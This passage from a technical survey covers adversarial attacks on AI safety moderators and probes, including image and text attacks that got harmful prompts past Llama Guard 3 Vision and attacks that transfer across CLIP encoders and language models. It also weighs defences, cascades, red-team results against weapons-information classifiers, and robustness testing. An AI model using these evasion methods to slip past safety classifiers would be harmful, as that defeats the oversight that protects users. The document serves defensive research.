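A prompt with an image score of 0.3 and a text score of 0.9 gets a total score of 0.4, so the moderator flags it. An attacker who lowers the image score to −0.2 reduces the total to −0.1 without changing the text. A separate rule that flags text scores above 0.8 would stop this attack, but it wouldn't protect against prompts that are harmful only when the image and text are combined.

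Generative guard models combine the parts in a more complicated way. *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024) describes a guard that Meta built by fine-tuning an 11-billion-parameter vision-language model. The guard receives a list of 13 hazards and a conversation with one image, then writes "safe" or "unsafe" and names any hazards it found. It can check the user's prompt or the assistant's response.

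Chi and colleagues attacked the guard using full access to its weights. They used PGD on the images in 100 harmful conversations. They used GCG, the token search described earlier, on another 100 harmful conversations, which had no images, to find extra text that made a "safe" verdict more probable. The table shows the percentage of harmful items that the guard labelled safe.

| What the guard checked | What the attacker changed | Before | After |
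|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Image, up to 8/255 | 21 | 70 |
| Prompt | Image, no limit | 21 | 82 |
| Response | Image, up to 8/255 | 6 | 22 |
| Response | Image, no limit | 6 | 27 |
| Prompt | Text added to the prompt | 4 | 72 |
| Response | Text added to the prompt | 16 | 30 |
| Response | Text added to the response | 16 | 75 |

The guard was much harder to fool when it checked a response and the attacker could change only the prompt. Chi and colleagues think this is because it relied mainly on the response, which the attack left untouched. Adding text to the response worked far better but is much less practical, because the attacker would have to make the assistant repeat the text exactly without seeing the response in advance, or find one text that works for any response.

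They recommend checking both the prompt and the response, so an altered image would have to pass both checks. If the search was thorough, this could happen for at most 22% of the conversations at a budget of 8/255, because no more than that passed the response check.

The search may not have been thorough. The published step size is 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is more than three times the smallest budget of 8/255, so the search could only jump between extreme changes. With a smaller step, the attack might succeed more often at that budget. Even with no limit on changes to the image, the attack failed on 18% of prompts. The text alone may have been enough to get these prompts flagged, or the search may have got stuck.

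The guard's miss rate for harmful prompts before any attack is uncertain too. It was 21% in the image test but 38% on Meta's full internal test set. The 100 conversations may have been easier than average, in which case the attack would probably succeed more often on the full set.

Chi and colleagues never changed an image and its accompanying text together. An attacker who can change both can still choose to change only one, and may also be able to combine two changes that fail separately. The experiment also tested the guard without the assistant it protects. A real attacker also needs the assistant to answer the harmful request, and an image optimised to fool the guard might make the assistant less likely to understand or answer that request.

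### Newer guards

Developers have since extended both designs to more kinds of input. In *OMNIGUARD*, Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025) built an embedding-based moderator inside a multimodal language model. They looked for internal representations that were similar for the same content in different languages or formats, then trained a classifier on them to detect harmful prompts. They report accuracy 20.44% higher than the strongest earlier method on image-based prompts.

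This classifier is similar to the concept probes in earlier sections. It relies on a harmful image and the corresponding text having similar activations, and an attacker may be able to exploit this by moving the image's activation towards that of a harmless text, as Zhang and colleagues did with ImageBind's embeddings. Whether this works would depend on the model and the layer.

A different system with almost the same name, *OmniGuard* (2025), is a generative moderator for text, images, video and audio. It outputs a verdict, the violated categories and a written explanation. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) presents another guard that reasons in text and covers the same four formats. Its 7-billion-parameter version averaged 86.39% on detecting harmful prompts and 72.85% on detecting harmful responses.

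These scores measure accuracy on benchmarks, not how the guards perform when an attacker optimises an input within a stated budget. LAION's detector also did very well on ordinary images, scoring 99.6%, but fell to 0% under attack.

A guard model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict could be harder to attack, because the attacker has to influence a longer text. But the model bases that reasoning on the same altered image, so it may produce a plausible explanation for a wrong verdict, much as an attacked bottleneck model outputs false concepts. To test this, researchers would need to optimise the image and the text together against the final verdict and check whether the explanation reveals the error.

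## Does an attack built on one model work on another?

An attack built on one model often works on another, but usually less well. Brown and Kvinge's altered photographs of stripes also hid the importance of stripes in two networks that weren't used to build the attack. Li and colleagues' altered texts changed the SAE readings of other language models. Attacks carry over best when they only have to disrupt a reading and the attacker builds them on many models at once. An attack that has to produce one exact reading may carry over only weakly.

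### What can carry over

In a transfer attack, the attacker optimises an input on a model they have, called a surrogate, and then submits it to the target. The target may be a probe at another layer of the same network, a different network, or another classifier on the same encoder. In an attack of the last kind, attackers who knew only the CLIP encoder used by LAION's detector were able to fool the detector.

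An attack's method can carry over to a model that takes a different kind of input, but its specific perturbations can't, because pixel changes can't be added to a sentence. *HotFlip*, for example, uses the same linear estimate for tokens that the fast gradient sign method uses for pixels.

### From InceptionV1 to other layers and networks

Brown and Kvinge made a set of altered striped photographs for each of several layers of InceptionV1, then ran TCAV on each set at the layer it was made for and at other layers. The table gives the "striped" scores for the zebra class.

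| Layer the attack targeted | Score at mixed3a | Score at mixed3b | Score at mixed4a | Score at mixed4b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| mixed3a | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| mixed3b | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| mixed4a | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| mixed4b | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.42 |

The attacked scores average 0.36 where the attack and TCAV used the same layer, and 0.30 where they used different ones. Using different layers didn't weaken the attack, but the margins of error reach 0.11, so the results don't show that it helped. One likely reason is that the attack moves each image's activation towards that of unrelated photographs, rather than optimising the TCAV score directly. To do this at a late layer, it has to change the activations of earlier layers, and a change at an early layer affects every layer after it.

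Brown and Kvinge then used the photographs altered on InceptionV1 to interpret MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network, and a Vision Transformer, which splits an image into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. The "striped" score for zebras fell significantly at all three MobileNetV2 layers tested and at four of the five transformer blocks.

They call the transfer between architectures "moderate". They do not report a comparison with random noise for these two networks, although noise alone had lowered the score considerably at one layer of InceptionV1. All three networks were trained on ImageNet, so the result may not extend to a network trained on other images.

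### Altered texts on another language model

Li and colleagues took texts they had altered to fool one language model's SAE and gave them unchanged to another model. They compared only whole readings, not individual latents, because latents with the same number in two models' SAEs don't correspond. The texts still moved the second model's reading towards the unrelated text and away from the original, but less than on the model they were made for. Li and colleagues call this loss "notable" in one place and "marginal" in another.

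The movement away from the original is weak evidence of transfer, because even an unoptimised synonym reduced the overlap by about 30%, and a stray fragment of code might reduce it further in any model. The movement towards a chosen text is stronger evidence, since an arbitrary token is less likely to cause it. Testing random tokens on the second model would show how much of each effect comes from the attack.

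Text attacks are also harder to transfer because language models split text into tokens differently, a problem that image attacks don't have. A fragment that is one token for Gemma 2 may be several for Llama 3.

### Why would two models share a weakness?

Write g for the gradient of the surrogate's concept score and g′ for that of the target's score on the same image. With a Euclidean budget, the attacker moves the image along g. The effect on the target, as a share of what the best attack on the target would achieve, is approximately

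cos(g, g′) = g · g′ / (‖g‖ ‖g′‖)

If the cosine is 0.25, the attacker needs a change about four times as long. That may still be invisible, because the best attack is often far too small for a person to notice. Two random directions in the space of the zebra photograph's 150,528 pixel values would typically have a cosine of about 0.003. Transfer therefore requires only a little similarity between the models.

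The similarity probably comes from training. Networks that learn similar tasks from similar data tend to rely on the same patterns, even if their architectures differ. These patterns include the faint textures that Ilyas and colleagues blamed for adversarial examples.

Evidence from language models supports this. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) found that jailbreaks, prompts that make a model answer requests it should refuse, were more likely to transfer between models with more similar representations. This is a correlation, but training one model to imitate another's harmless responses also improved transfer, which suggests that similarity helps cause transfer.

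### One pattern against nine CLIP encoders

*X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) searched for a single pattern of pixel changes that would fool many CLIP encoders on any image. The pattern could change each pixel value by at most 12/255. Each step of the search used a few encoders from a pool, favouring those the current pattern fooled least, and adjusted the pattern to push those encoders' embeddings of the altered images away from their embeddings of the originals.

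The researchers added the finished pattern to images from eight datasets and tested nine encoders that weren't in the pool. Each encoder classified an image by finding the closest caption. The table shows the average share of their original accuracy that the encoders lost, so a fall from 80% to 20% counts as a 75% loss.

| Encoders in the pool | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Average of eight datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
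| 1 | 72.7% | 31.2% | 48.4% |
| 16 | 86.6% | 56.0% | 69.2% |
| 32 | 86.9% | 62.8% | 73.6% |
| 64 | 87.6% | 63.4% | 75.6% |

A simplified model shows why a larger pool of encoders helps and why the gain shrinks as the pool grows. Suppose each encoder's gradient is the sum of a part shared by all encoders and a part of its own, with all these parts equally long and perpendicular to one another. The gradients of any two encoders then have a cosine of 0.5. Averaging the gradients of 16 encoders keeps the shared part and mostly cancels the individual parts, which raises the cosine with a new encoder's gradient to 0.69. With 64 encoders it is 0.70, and it can never exceed 0.71, because the average doesn't include the new encoder's own part.

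Attacks transfer unevenly between real encoders. Patterns built on convolutional encoders worked poorly against Vision Transformers, but patterns built on transformers could also fool convolutional encoders. The weakness isn't specific to CLIP's training, since an earlier method that used ordinary image classifiers as surrogates reduced the nine encoders' accuracy by 50.8%, slightly more than the pattern built on a single CLIP encoder did.

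The pattern from the largest pool also lowered four vision-language models' scores at describing images and answering questions about them by 4% to 67%, depending on the model and dataset. None of these tests involved a moderation decision. Pushing an unsafe image's embedding away from its original position might hide the image from a filter, but an attacker who doesn't choose where the embedding ends up can't be sure it will.

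Attacks that leave CLIP's answer unchanged can also transfer between models. In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) altered images to move a concept's heatmap, which shows the patches whose embeddings best match the concept's text. When they tested the attack on the encoder used to build it, roughly four in ten of the highlighted patches changed. When they built it on CLIP ViT-B/32 and tested it on the larger ViT-L/14, a little under a quarter changed. (These shares follow from the published overlap scores of 0.44–0.47 and 0.63.) The paper calls the transfer "strong" in its introduction and "moderate" in its results, and "moderate" fits the numbers better.

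*SPOOK* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) reports that a more specific attack transferred only weakly between CLIP and DINOv3, a newer version of DINO. The attack started with a blank white image, tried random changes to single colour values, and kept those that raised the image's similarity to a chosen caption. After 50,000 tries, the image typically looked like a white canvas with a few coloured dots. On the CLIP encoder used to make the images, the intended caption was the best match 94.1% of the time.

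This is consistent with the results for the universal pattern, which only has to stop an encoder from matching an image to its correct caption, whereas a dotted canvas has to match one caption better than 999 others. The search for the dots also used a single encoder, so it didn't favour patterns that other encoders share. And DINOv3 was trained without text, so it may have less in common with CLIP than two CLIP encoders have with each other.

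### When each model has its own geometry

Attacks on the input tend to transfer from one model to another, while changes made directly to the activations usually don't. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue that this is because two networks can use the same patterns in an image and still arrange their activations differently.

For example, suppose one network stores stripes in the first entry of its activation and brightness in the second, while another stores them in the opposite order. A zebra photograph gives (2, 1) in the first network and (1, 2) in the second. Each network's probe reads the stripe entry, so both scores are 2. If an attacker alters the photograph so that the stripe entry falls by 3 in both networks, both scores become −1. But if the attacker adds (−3, 0) directly to each activation, the first score becomes −1 and the second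 stays at 2, because the change lowers the second network's brightness entry instead.

The researchers generalise this to a second network whose activations are a randomly rotated or reflected copy of the first's. A direct change moves the second network's score in the wrong direction half the time. Ignoring the sign, the average share of the effect that survives is about

√(2 / (πH))

where H is the number of entries in the activation. For the 2,048 entries of ResNet-50's final activation, this is about 1.8%. A change to the pixels keeps its whole effect, since the two networks give the same output for every image.

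A test of the idea used ten ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seed. Pixel changes worked about as well, or slightly less well, on networks that weren't used to build the attack. But the smallest limit on pixel changes was 0.25, about eight times the usual 8/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the experiment is weak evidence about changes too small to see. Direct changes to activations rarely transferred, and the exceptions were at the first layer, where the networks may not have diverged much. Using more networks to build the attack didn't improve transfer, unlike in the CLIP experiment, perhaps because these networks were already very similar.

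Brown and Kvinge's attack targets an activation by changing the image's pixels, so its success on other networks fits this account. Schnoor and colleagues' attack manipulates the concept vector directly, so it would probably not work on a network with a different geometry.

Closely related models are an exception. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues optimised 80 token embeddings that didn't have to correspond to real tokens and put them in front of harmful requests. These embeddings rarely worked on independently developed language models but often did on differently fine-tuned versions of the same Llama 3 model. The average cosine similarity between activations was above 0.9 for the fine-tuned versions and below 0.05 for the independent models. This agrees with the earlier finding that probes mostly still work on a model's successors.

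The account may also explain why, in two studies from 2024, images optimised to make one vision-language model answer harmful requests didn't work on others. Many of these models have an adapter that converts the image encoder's output into input for the language model. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues found that different adapters arrange image representations very differently, so an altered image affects the language model much like a direct change to its activations. When they optimised the change just after the adapter, it did transfer. Text attacks built on two of the models had success rates between 0% and 100% on 14 others. The universal CLIP pattern shows that image attacks can still disrupt several vision-language models, even if it is harder to make the models give a particular harmful answer.

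### What does a defender gain from secrecy?

Keeping the probe secret adds little protection if the encoder is public, as the attack on LAION's detector showed. Hiding which layer the probe uses may not help either, since Brown and Kvinge's attack worked just as well when they chose the wrong layer.

Keeping the encoder secret protects better, especially against an attacker who needs one specific result. Images optimised only on public encoders rarely fooled the classifier built on Amazon's Titan. Zhang and colleagues needed repeated queries to do much better, so a large part of the protection depends on hiding the encoder's outputs too.

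Keeping a model secret also gives less protection if it is derived from a public one. *One Leak Away* (2025) trained classifiers on the activations of a public language model to predict which jailbreaks would work on an unseen fine-tuned version. For versions of Llama-2-7b-chat, the predictions were about 75% accurate or better from roughly the 15th layer onwards. An attacker could use such predictions to select promising inputs before querying the real system. If the target is not derived from a public model, the attacker may be able to train a closer surrogate on the target's harmless responses. A developer could instead try to deliberately make the model's geometry unusual, as *AnchorRep* (2026) proposes for language models.

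Even a low transfer rate, like a low failure rate under random typos, is a weak guarantee if the attacker can keep submitting new inputs.

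## Which defences work, and how should they be tested?

Training the encoder on attacked images is the best-supported defence for image probes. In one test, a detector built on such an encoder caught 82.8% of attacked unsafe images, compared with 4.2% for one built on ordinary CLIP. For text, better probe designs and cascades with larger classifiers catch more known attacks with little overhead, but their developers have published little evidence that these defences withstand an attacker who optimises against them.

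### Training the encoder to resist changes

The attack on LAION's detector showed that a classifier head inherits the weaknesses of its encoder. Retraining the head only changes which shifts in the embedding affect its output, so a more thorough defence reduces how far an attack can shift the embedding.

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, introduced a method for this called FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings). Write E for the original CLIP image encoder and E′ for the copy being trained. For each training image x, FARE minimises

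the largest value of ‖E′(x + δ) − E(x)‖² over all changes δ within the budget

Each training step uses ten steps of PGD to find a change to the image, within the perturbation budget, that moves the new encoder's embedding far from the original one, then adjusts the encoder to bring the embedding back. The budget also allows no change at all, so the new encoder must also keep unaltered images close to their original embeddings. Existing heads and concept vectors can therefore stay in use. The training needed no labels and only about 0.2% of the compute used to train the original CLIP.

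The same idea protects filters that compare images with text. Schlarmann and colleagues proved that if an embedding moves by a distance D, its cosine similarity with any text changes by at most 2D divided by the embedding's length. For example, if the length is 10 and an attack moves the embedding by 0.5, no similarity can change by more than 0.1.

Croce and colleagues tested FARE on their detector that copies the label of the most similar image in a labelled collection. They used the same grey-box attack as before, with a budget of 8/255, twice the training budget. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly. The last row is for two detectors combined, where an image counts as unsafe if either one flags it.

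| Detector | Unsafe, no attack | Unsafe, attacked | Safe, no attack | Safe, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison using ordinary CLIP | 99.4 | 4.2 | 95.4 | 0.0 |
| Comparison using FARE | 98.4 | 82.8 | 92.2 | 56.4 |
| LAION's detector | 99.6 | 28.2 | 98.2 | 13.1 |
| LAION's detector or FARE | 99.8 | 91.0 | 89.6 | 9.3 |

FARE lowered accuracy by one percentage point on ordinary unsafe images and by about three on safe ones. It also worked on DINO. In the version of the test with a middle category for borderline images, detection of attacked unsafe images rose from 12.7% to 67.1%.

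Training on attacked images doesn't always preserve the concepts a filter needs. An earlier method, TeCoA, trains the encoder to match attacked ImageNet pictures to the captions of their classes, which can distort how the encoder represents everything outside those classes. In the test with the middle category, one TeCoA encoder recognised 32.2% of unsafe images before any attack, compared with 94.8% for the FARE version of the same encoder.

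Training a model to resist attacks can even improve its performance when it isn't under attack. Before FARE training, the large CLIP model agreed with people on 81.7% of image comparisons, and on none under attack. Afterwards, it agreed on 87.2% without an attack and 65.4% under attack. Croce and colleagues suggest that the training suppresses fragile patterns that people ignore.

On other tasks, the developer has to choose how much accuracy to give up for robustness. Schlarmann and colleagues put FARE encoders into LLaVA without retraining its language model and averaged its scores on two captioning and two question-answering tasks. With the original encoder, the average fell from 76.2 to 1.0 under attacks of 4/255. With a FARE encoder trained at 2/255, it fell from 71.1 to 20.1, and with one trained at 4/255, it fell from 65.0 to 26.3. Even the most robust model lost more than half of its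 score, so a generative moderator with a FARE encoder could still be fairly easy to fool.

### Why two detectors help in only one direction

Combining LAION's detector with the FARE detector raised detection of attacked unsafe images to 91.0%, but the pair correctly passed only 9.3% of attacked safe images. Both results occur because the pair flags an image when either detector does.

An attacker has to fool both detectors to hide an unsafe image. The attack on LAION's detector succeeded on 71.8% of unsafe images and the attack on the FARE detector on 17.2%. If these successes were independent, both attacks would succeed on about 12% of images. Both succeeded on 9%, so the two detectors failed on the same image less often than independence would predict.

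When either detector can flag an image, an attacker only has to fool the weaker one to get a safe image flagged. LAION's detector alone passed 13.1% of attacked safe images, so the pair can pass no more than that. Requiring both detectors to flag an image would protect safe images, but an attacker could then hide an unsafe image by fooling either detector.

Croce and colleagues consider the loss of safe images acceptable for cleaning a dataset, but the loss is substantial. Even without an attack, the pair of detectors wrongly flagged 10.4% of safe images, compared with 1.8% for LAION's detector alone. If the same rates held across LAION-5B, and nearly all of it were safe, the pair would remove about 500 million more harmless pictures than LAION's detector alone. The tradeoff is worse for a service that removes users' posts, since anyone could get a harmless picture taken down by altering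 a copy and posting it.

The 91.0% also depends on what the attacker knows. Croce and colleagues attacked the two detectors separately and counted an image as missed only if both attacks succeeded. A joint attack can't do better than the strongest possible separate attacks, because any change that fools both detectors also fools each one alone. But the attack on the LAION detector wasn't the strongest possible, since an attacker who also has LAION's head fools that detector every time. Against this attacker, the test supports at most the 82.8% that the FARE detector caught by itself. An attacker who knew the FARE detector's labelled collection might lower that figure too, by aiming for the nearest safe image in it.

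### What a certificate can guarantee

A certificate proves that no attack exists within a stated budget. Suppose that changing an image by a Euclidean length of ‖δ‖ never moves the activation by more than L times as much:

‖h(x + δ) − h(x)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖

The probe's score then changes by at most ‖w‖L‖δ‖. To flip the reading, this change must be at least as large as |s(x)|. No change shorter than

|s(x)| / (L‖w‖)

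can flip the probe. This is the activation's distance from the boundary, divided by L. For the toy zebra, that distance was 0.80, so an L of 1 certifies every change up to a length of 0.80.

Even this certificate doesn't cover adding 1/255 to each pixel value of a photograph of the usual size, an invisible change with a length of about 1.5. L would have to be below about 0.53 to cover it.

The L that a developer can prove for a deep network is usually far larger. The simplest way to calculate a valid L is to take the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a change and multiply these factors together. With 50 layers that each stretch a change by at most 1.2, L is about 9,100, and the certified length for the zebra falls to 0.00009. Changing one pixel value by 1/255 exceeds that. This L is usually larger than necessary, because a single change rarely gets the greatest stretch from every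 layer. But if an attack works, even the smallest valid L can't be small. For example, if an attack moves the activation by 0.8 with a pixel change of length 0.1, L must be at least 8.

Developers can instead build a network whose L is at most 1, as Ghazanfari and colleagues did with LipSim, an image-similarity model. In the test with the middle category, Croce and colleagues found that a detector based on LipSim caught only 61.6% of ordinary unsafe images, compared with 91.6% for ordinary CLIP and 92.2% for FARE. Under attack, LipSim's detector caught 25.8%, while FARE's, which has no guarantee, caught 75.0%. These results are consistent with LipSim's guarantee, because the attack could change an image by a length of up to about 12, and a certificate covers only much smaller changes.

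Randomised smoothing avoids the need to know L. The developer makes many copies of the image, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each, and reports the reading that the probe gives most often. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and the probe reads "striped" on a share p of all possible noisy copies, where p is above one half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no change shorter than

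σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the majority reading. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard Gaussian variable stays below with probability p. If σ is 0.25 and p is 0.99, the certified length is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58.

The guarantee works because a small shift of the image barely changes the set of noisy copies. It applies to any network, but more noise gives longer certificates only while the probe can still reliably detect stripes through it. The developer also has to estimate p from a limited number of copies. If 1,000 copies all give the same reading, the developer can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.993, which certifies a length of about 0.62. This takes 1,000 runs through the network for each image, and the certificate still doesn't cover a change of 1/255 to every pixel value.

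Neither method extends easily to text, because replacing one token can move its embedding farther than the certified length.

### Richer probes for text

Most text defences try to make the probe more accurate. One way is to let it combine entries of the activation. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, added products of entries to the usual weighted sum:

s = b + (weighted sum of the entries) + (weighted sum of products of two entries) + …

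For example, suppose harmful prompts have the activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and harmless ones have (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No flat boundary separates the two groups, but the product of the two entries is 1 for every harmful prompt and −1 for every harmless one.

A polynomial probe can be built in stages by training the linear part first, freezing it, and then adding higher-order terms one at a time. The probe can stop after the linear part if the answer is clear and compute further terms only for doubtful prompts. On WildGuardMix, a dataset with many deliberately deceptive prompts, polynomial probes were up to 10% more accurate than linear probes on some categories of harm. They were up to 6% more accurate than small neural networks of the same size. Stopping early gave about the same performance as computing every term.

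These are the best results among four language models, and the WildGuardMix prompts existed before the probes, so they were not designed to fool them. An attacker can follow the gradient of a polynomial probe just as they can with a linear probe.

Changing how a probe combines its token scores can also improve it. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared probes for detecting prompts about biological weapons in one of Anthropic's Claude models. Averaging over all tokens worked worst, because it dilutes the signal from a short dangerous passage in a long prompt. The best design without extra text keeps a running average that gives half its weight to the newest token, and uses the highest value that average reaches. If 10 consecutive tokens out of 1,000 score 1 and the rest score 0, the plain average is 0.01, while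 the running average peaks at 0.999.

This probe performed about as well as one that reads a later token, after an added question. Both performed at a level between those of two separate classifiers that used 2% and 9% as much compute as the main model, although the running-average probe added almost no compute.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* tested more designs for detecting prompts about cyberattacks. The researchers trained all the probes in the table on short prompts. The attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. The windowed version does this within every stretch of ten tokens and takes the highest result. The last row is for a language model that reads the prompt as text.

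| Classifier | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 0.5% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Windowed attention probe | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

The windowed design nearly solved the problem of long prompts but hardly helped against attacks in which another model had worked the harmful request into a story. The probe missed more than four in ten of these attacks, even though they weren't optimised against it. According to the paper, its techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

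*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) trained a linear probe on the activations of every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, joined into one long vector. On roughly 7,000 conversations written earlier by human attackers, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded against this probe. It nearly matched a separate language-model classifier, and probes using fewer layers did worse. But because the conversations were fixed before the test, the results don't show how well the probe resists someone attacking it directly. Such an attack may still work, since the probe produces one score with one gradient, and Brown and Kvinge's image attack affected several layers at once.

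### Cascades with a larger classifier

A probe uses so little compute that developers can run it on every input and call a larger classifier only when needed. The average compute per input for this cascade is the probe's compute plus the larger classifier's compute times the share of inputs passed on. If the larger classifier uses 100 units per input, and the probe uses 0.1 and passes on 5% of inputs, the cascade uses an average of 5.1 units per input.

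The Gemini system relies on the probe alone when its score is very low or very high, and sends the prompts in between to a language model. Sending 8% of prompts to the language model gave a lower error than using either the probe or the language model alone, though the margins of error were wide. The two Anthropic studies suggest why a weaker monitor can improve a stronger one. In the 2026 study, the probe's scores agreed less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other, so the probe and the classifier could each correct some of the other's errors.

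This kind of cascade uses the opposite rule to the pair of image detectors. The probe can clear an input by itself, so an attacker can get a harmful request through by fooling only the probe. Cunningham and colleagues warned about this in 2025 and noted that their own red-teamers, people hired to find attacks, had targeted different classifiers without knowing about the probes. A cautious threshold makes the attack harder. In Anthropic's later production system, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the next stage, although the system blocked only 0.05%. An attacker therefore has to make a harmful request look as harmless to the probe as the 94.5% of traffic it clears.

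Red-teamers did attack this later system directly, making about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues report one "high-risk vulnerability", meaning an attack that got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. No attack did this for all eight questions.

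This is the strongest published test of a text probe covered here, but one success in 198,000 attempts is too little evidence to compare the system reliably with others. An earlier cascade without a probe had five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 on average, and one or none almost half the time. The probe may therefore have made no difference to robustness, although it cut the cost about eightfold.

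Whether testers find an attack also depends on who they are. No participant in the paid programme found an attack on the earlier cascade that worked for all eight questions, but experts outside the programme later found one with substantial effort and automated tools.

### What a sound test includes

A robustness figure should be reported with the attacker, as the results for LAION's detector showed, and with the attack budget. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) compared defences for CLIP at several budgets and found that earlier ones degraded once the attack exceeded the strength they were set up for. One of them, hedge defence, fell to zero accuracy at 8/255, which a test at a single small budget would have missed.

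The attack must also target the whole system, including anything that processes the input first. This matters most for test-time defences, which alter the image or the computation without changing CLIP's weights. The defence in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025), for example, changes each image again to push its embedding away from where it started. If the tester attacks ordinary CLIP and only then switches the defence on, the result shows only how well the defence handles attacks that weren't designed to get past it.

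Their results can also vary widely between datasets. In *Backdoor as Probe* (2026), accuracy under attack with this defence ranged from 7.0% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, to 53.2% on STL-10.

A defended model should never be more accurate under the strongest attack than on the original images, because an attacker can always leave an image unchanged. Yet *ATAC* (2025), another test-time defence for CLIP, reports robust accuracy that sometimes exceeds its clean accuracy. In those cases the attack turned some wrong predictions into correct ones, so it wasn't a worst-case test.

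Three checks can reveal a search that got stuck. As the budget grows, accuracy should eventually reach zero, since an unlimited attacker can replace the entire picture. More iterations should make little further difference, and an attack without gradients shouldn't succeed where the gradient-based one failed. Croce and colleagues ran all three checks on their robust image comparisons. Accuracy fell to zero at large enough budgets. At a budget of 4/255, it was 74.3% after both 50 and 1,000 iterations. Adding 5,000 queries of Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps the useful ones, found no further failures. They didn't run these checks on the detector of unsafe images, so the 82.8% has weaker support.

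For text, the tester also has to confirm that an altered request is still harmful. In the Gemini study, a language model did this by checking whether the target model's response to each rewritten attack was harmful.

Finally, the test must report false alarms. One Gemini probe missed only 3.9% of the attacks rewritten as stories, compared with 42.5% for the windowed probe. But it also flagged 44% of long harmless prompts, which made it unusable at that threshold.

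### How a weak test can report perfect robustness

The invented zebra probe from the pixel example has a margin of 4 and an average gradient of 0.001 per pixel value. An attack of 8/255 lowered its score by 4.7 and flipped the reading. A developer might try to remove such attacks by rounding every pixel value to the nearest of 16 evenly spaced levels, 17/255 apart, before passing the image to the network.

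The developer runs PGD on the whole system. A tiny change to a pixel value almost never changes the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD never changes the image. The measured robust accuracy is 100%, and it stays the same after 1,000 more steps.

An attacker can simply ignore the rounding when computing the gradient, then move every pixel value by 8/255 in the direction that lowers the score. If the original values are spread evenly, 8 out of every 17 cross a rounding boundary, and each of these shifts by a full 17/255. The others don't change. The average shift is

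8/17 × 17/255 = 8/255

This is the same as without the defence, so if the score responds linearly and the crossings are unrelated to the size of the gradient, the score again falls by about 4.7, from 4 to −0.7, and the probe outputs "not striped".

Raising the limit on changes to the image would have exposed the faulty test. With no limit, the result under PGD would still have been 100%, even though an attacker could then replace the zebra with a blank picture.
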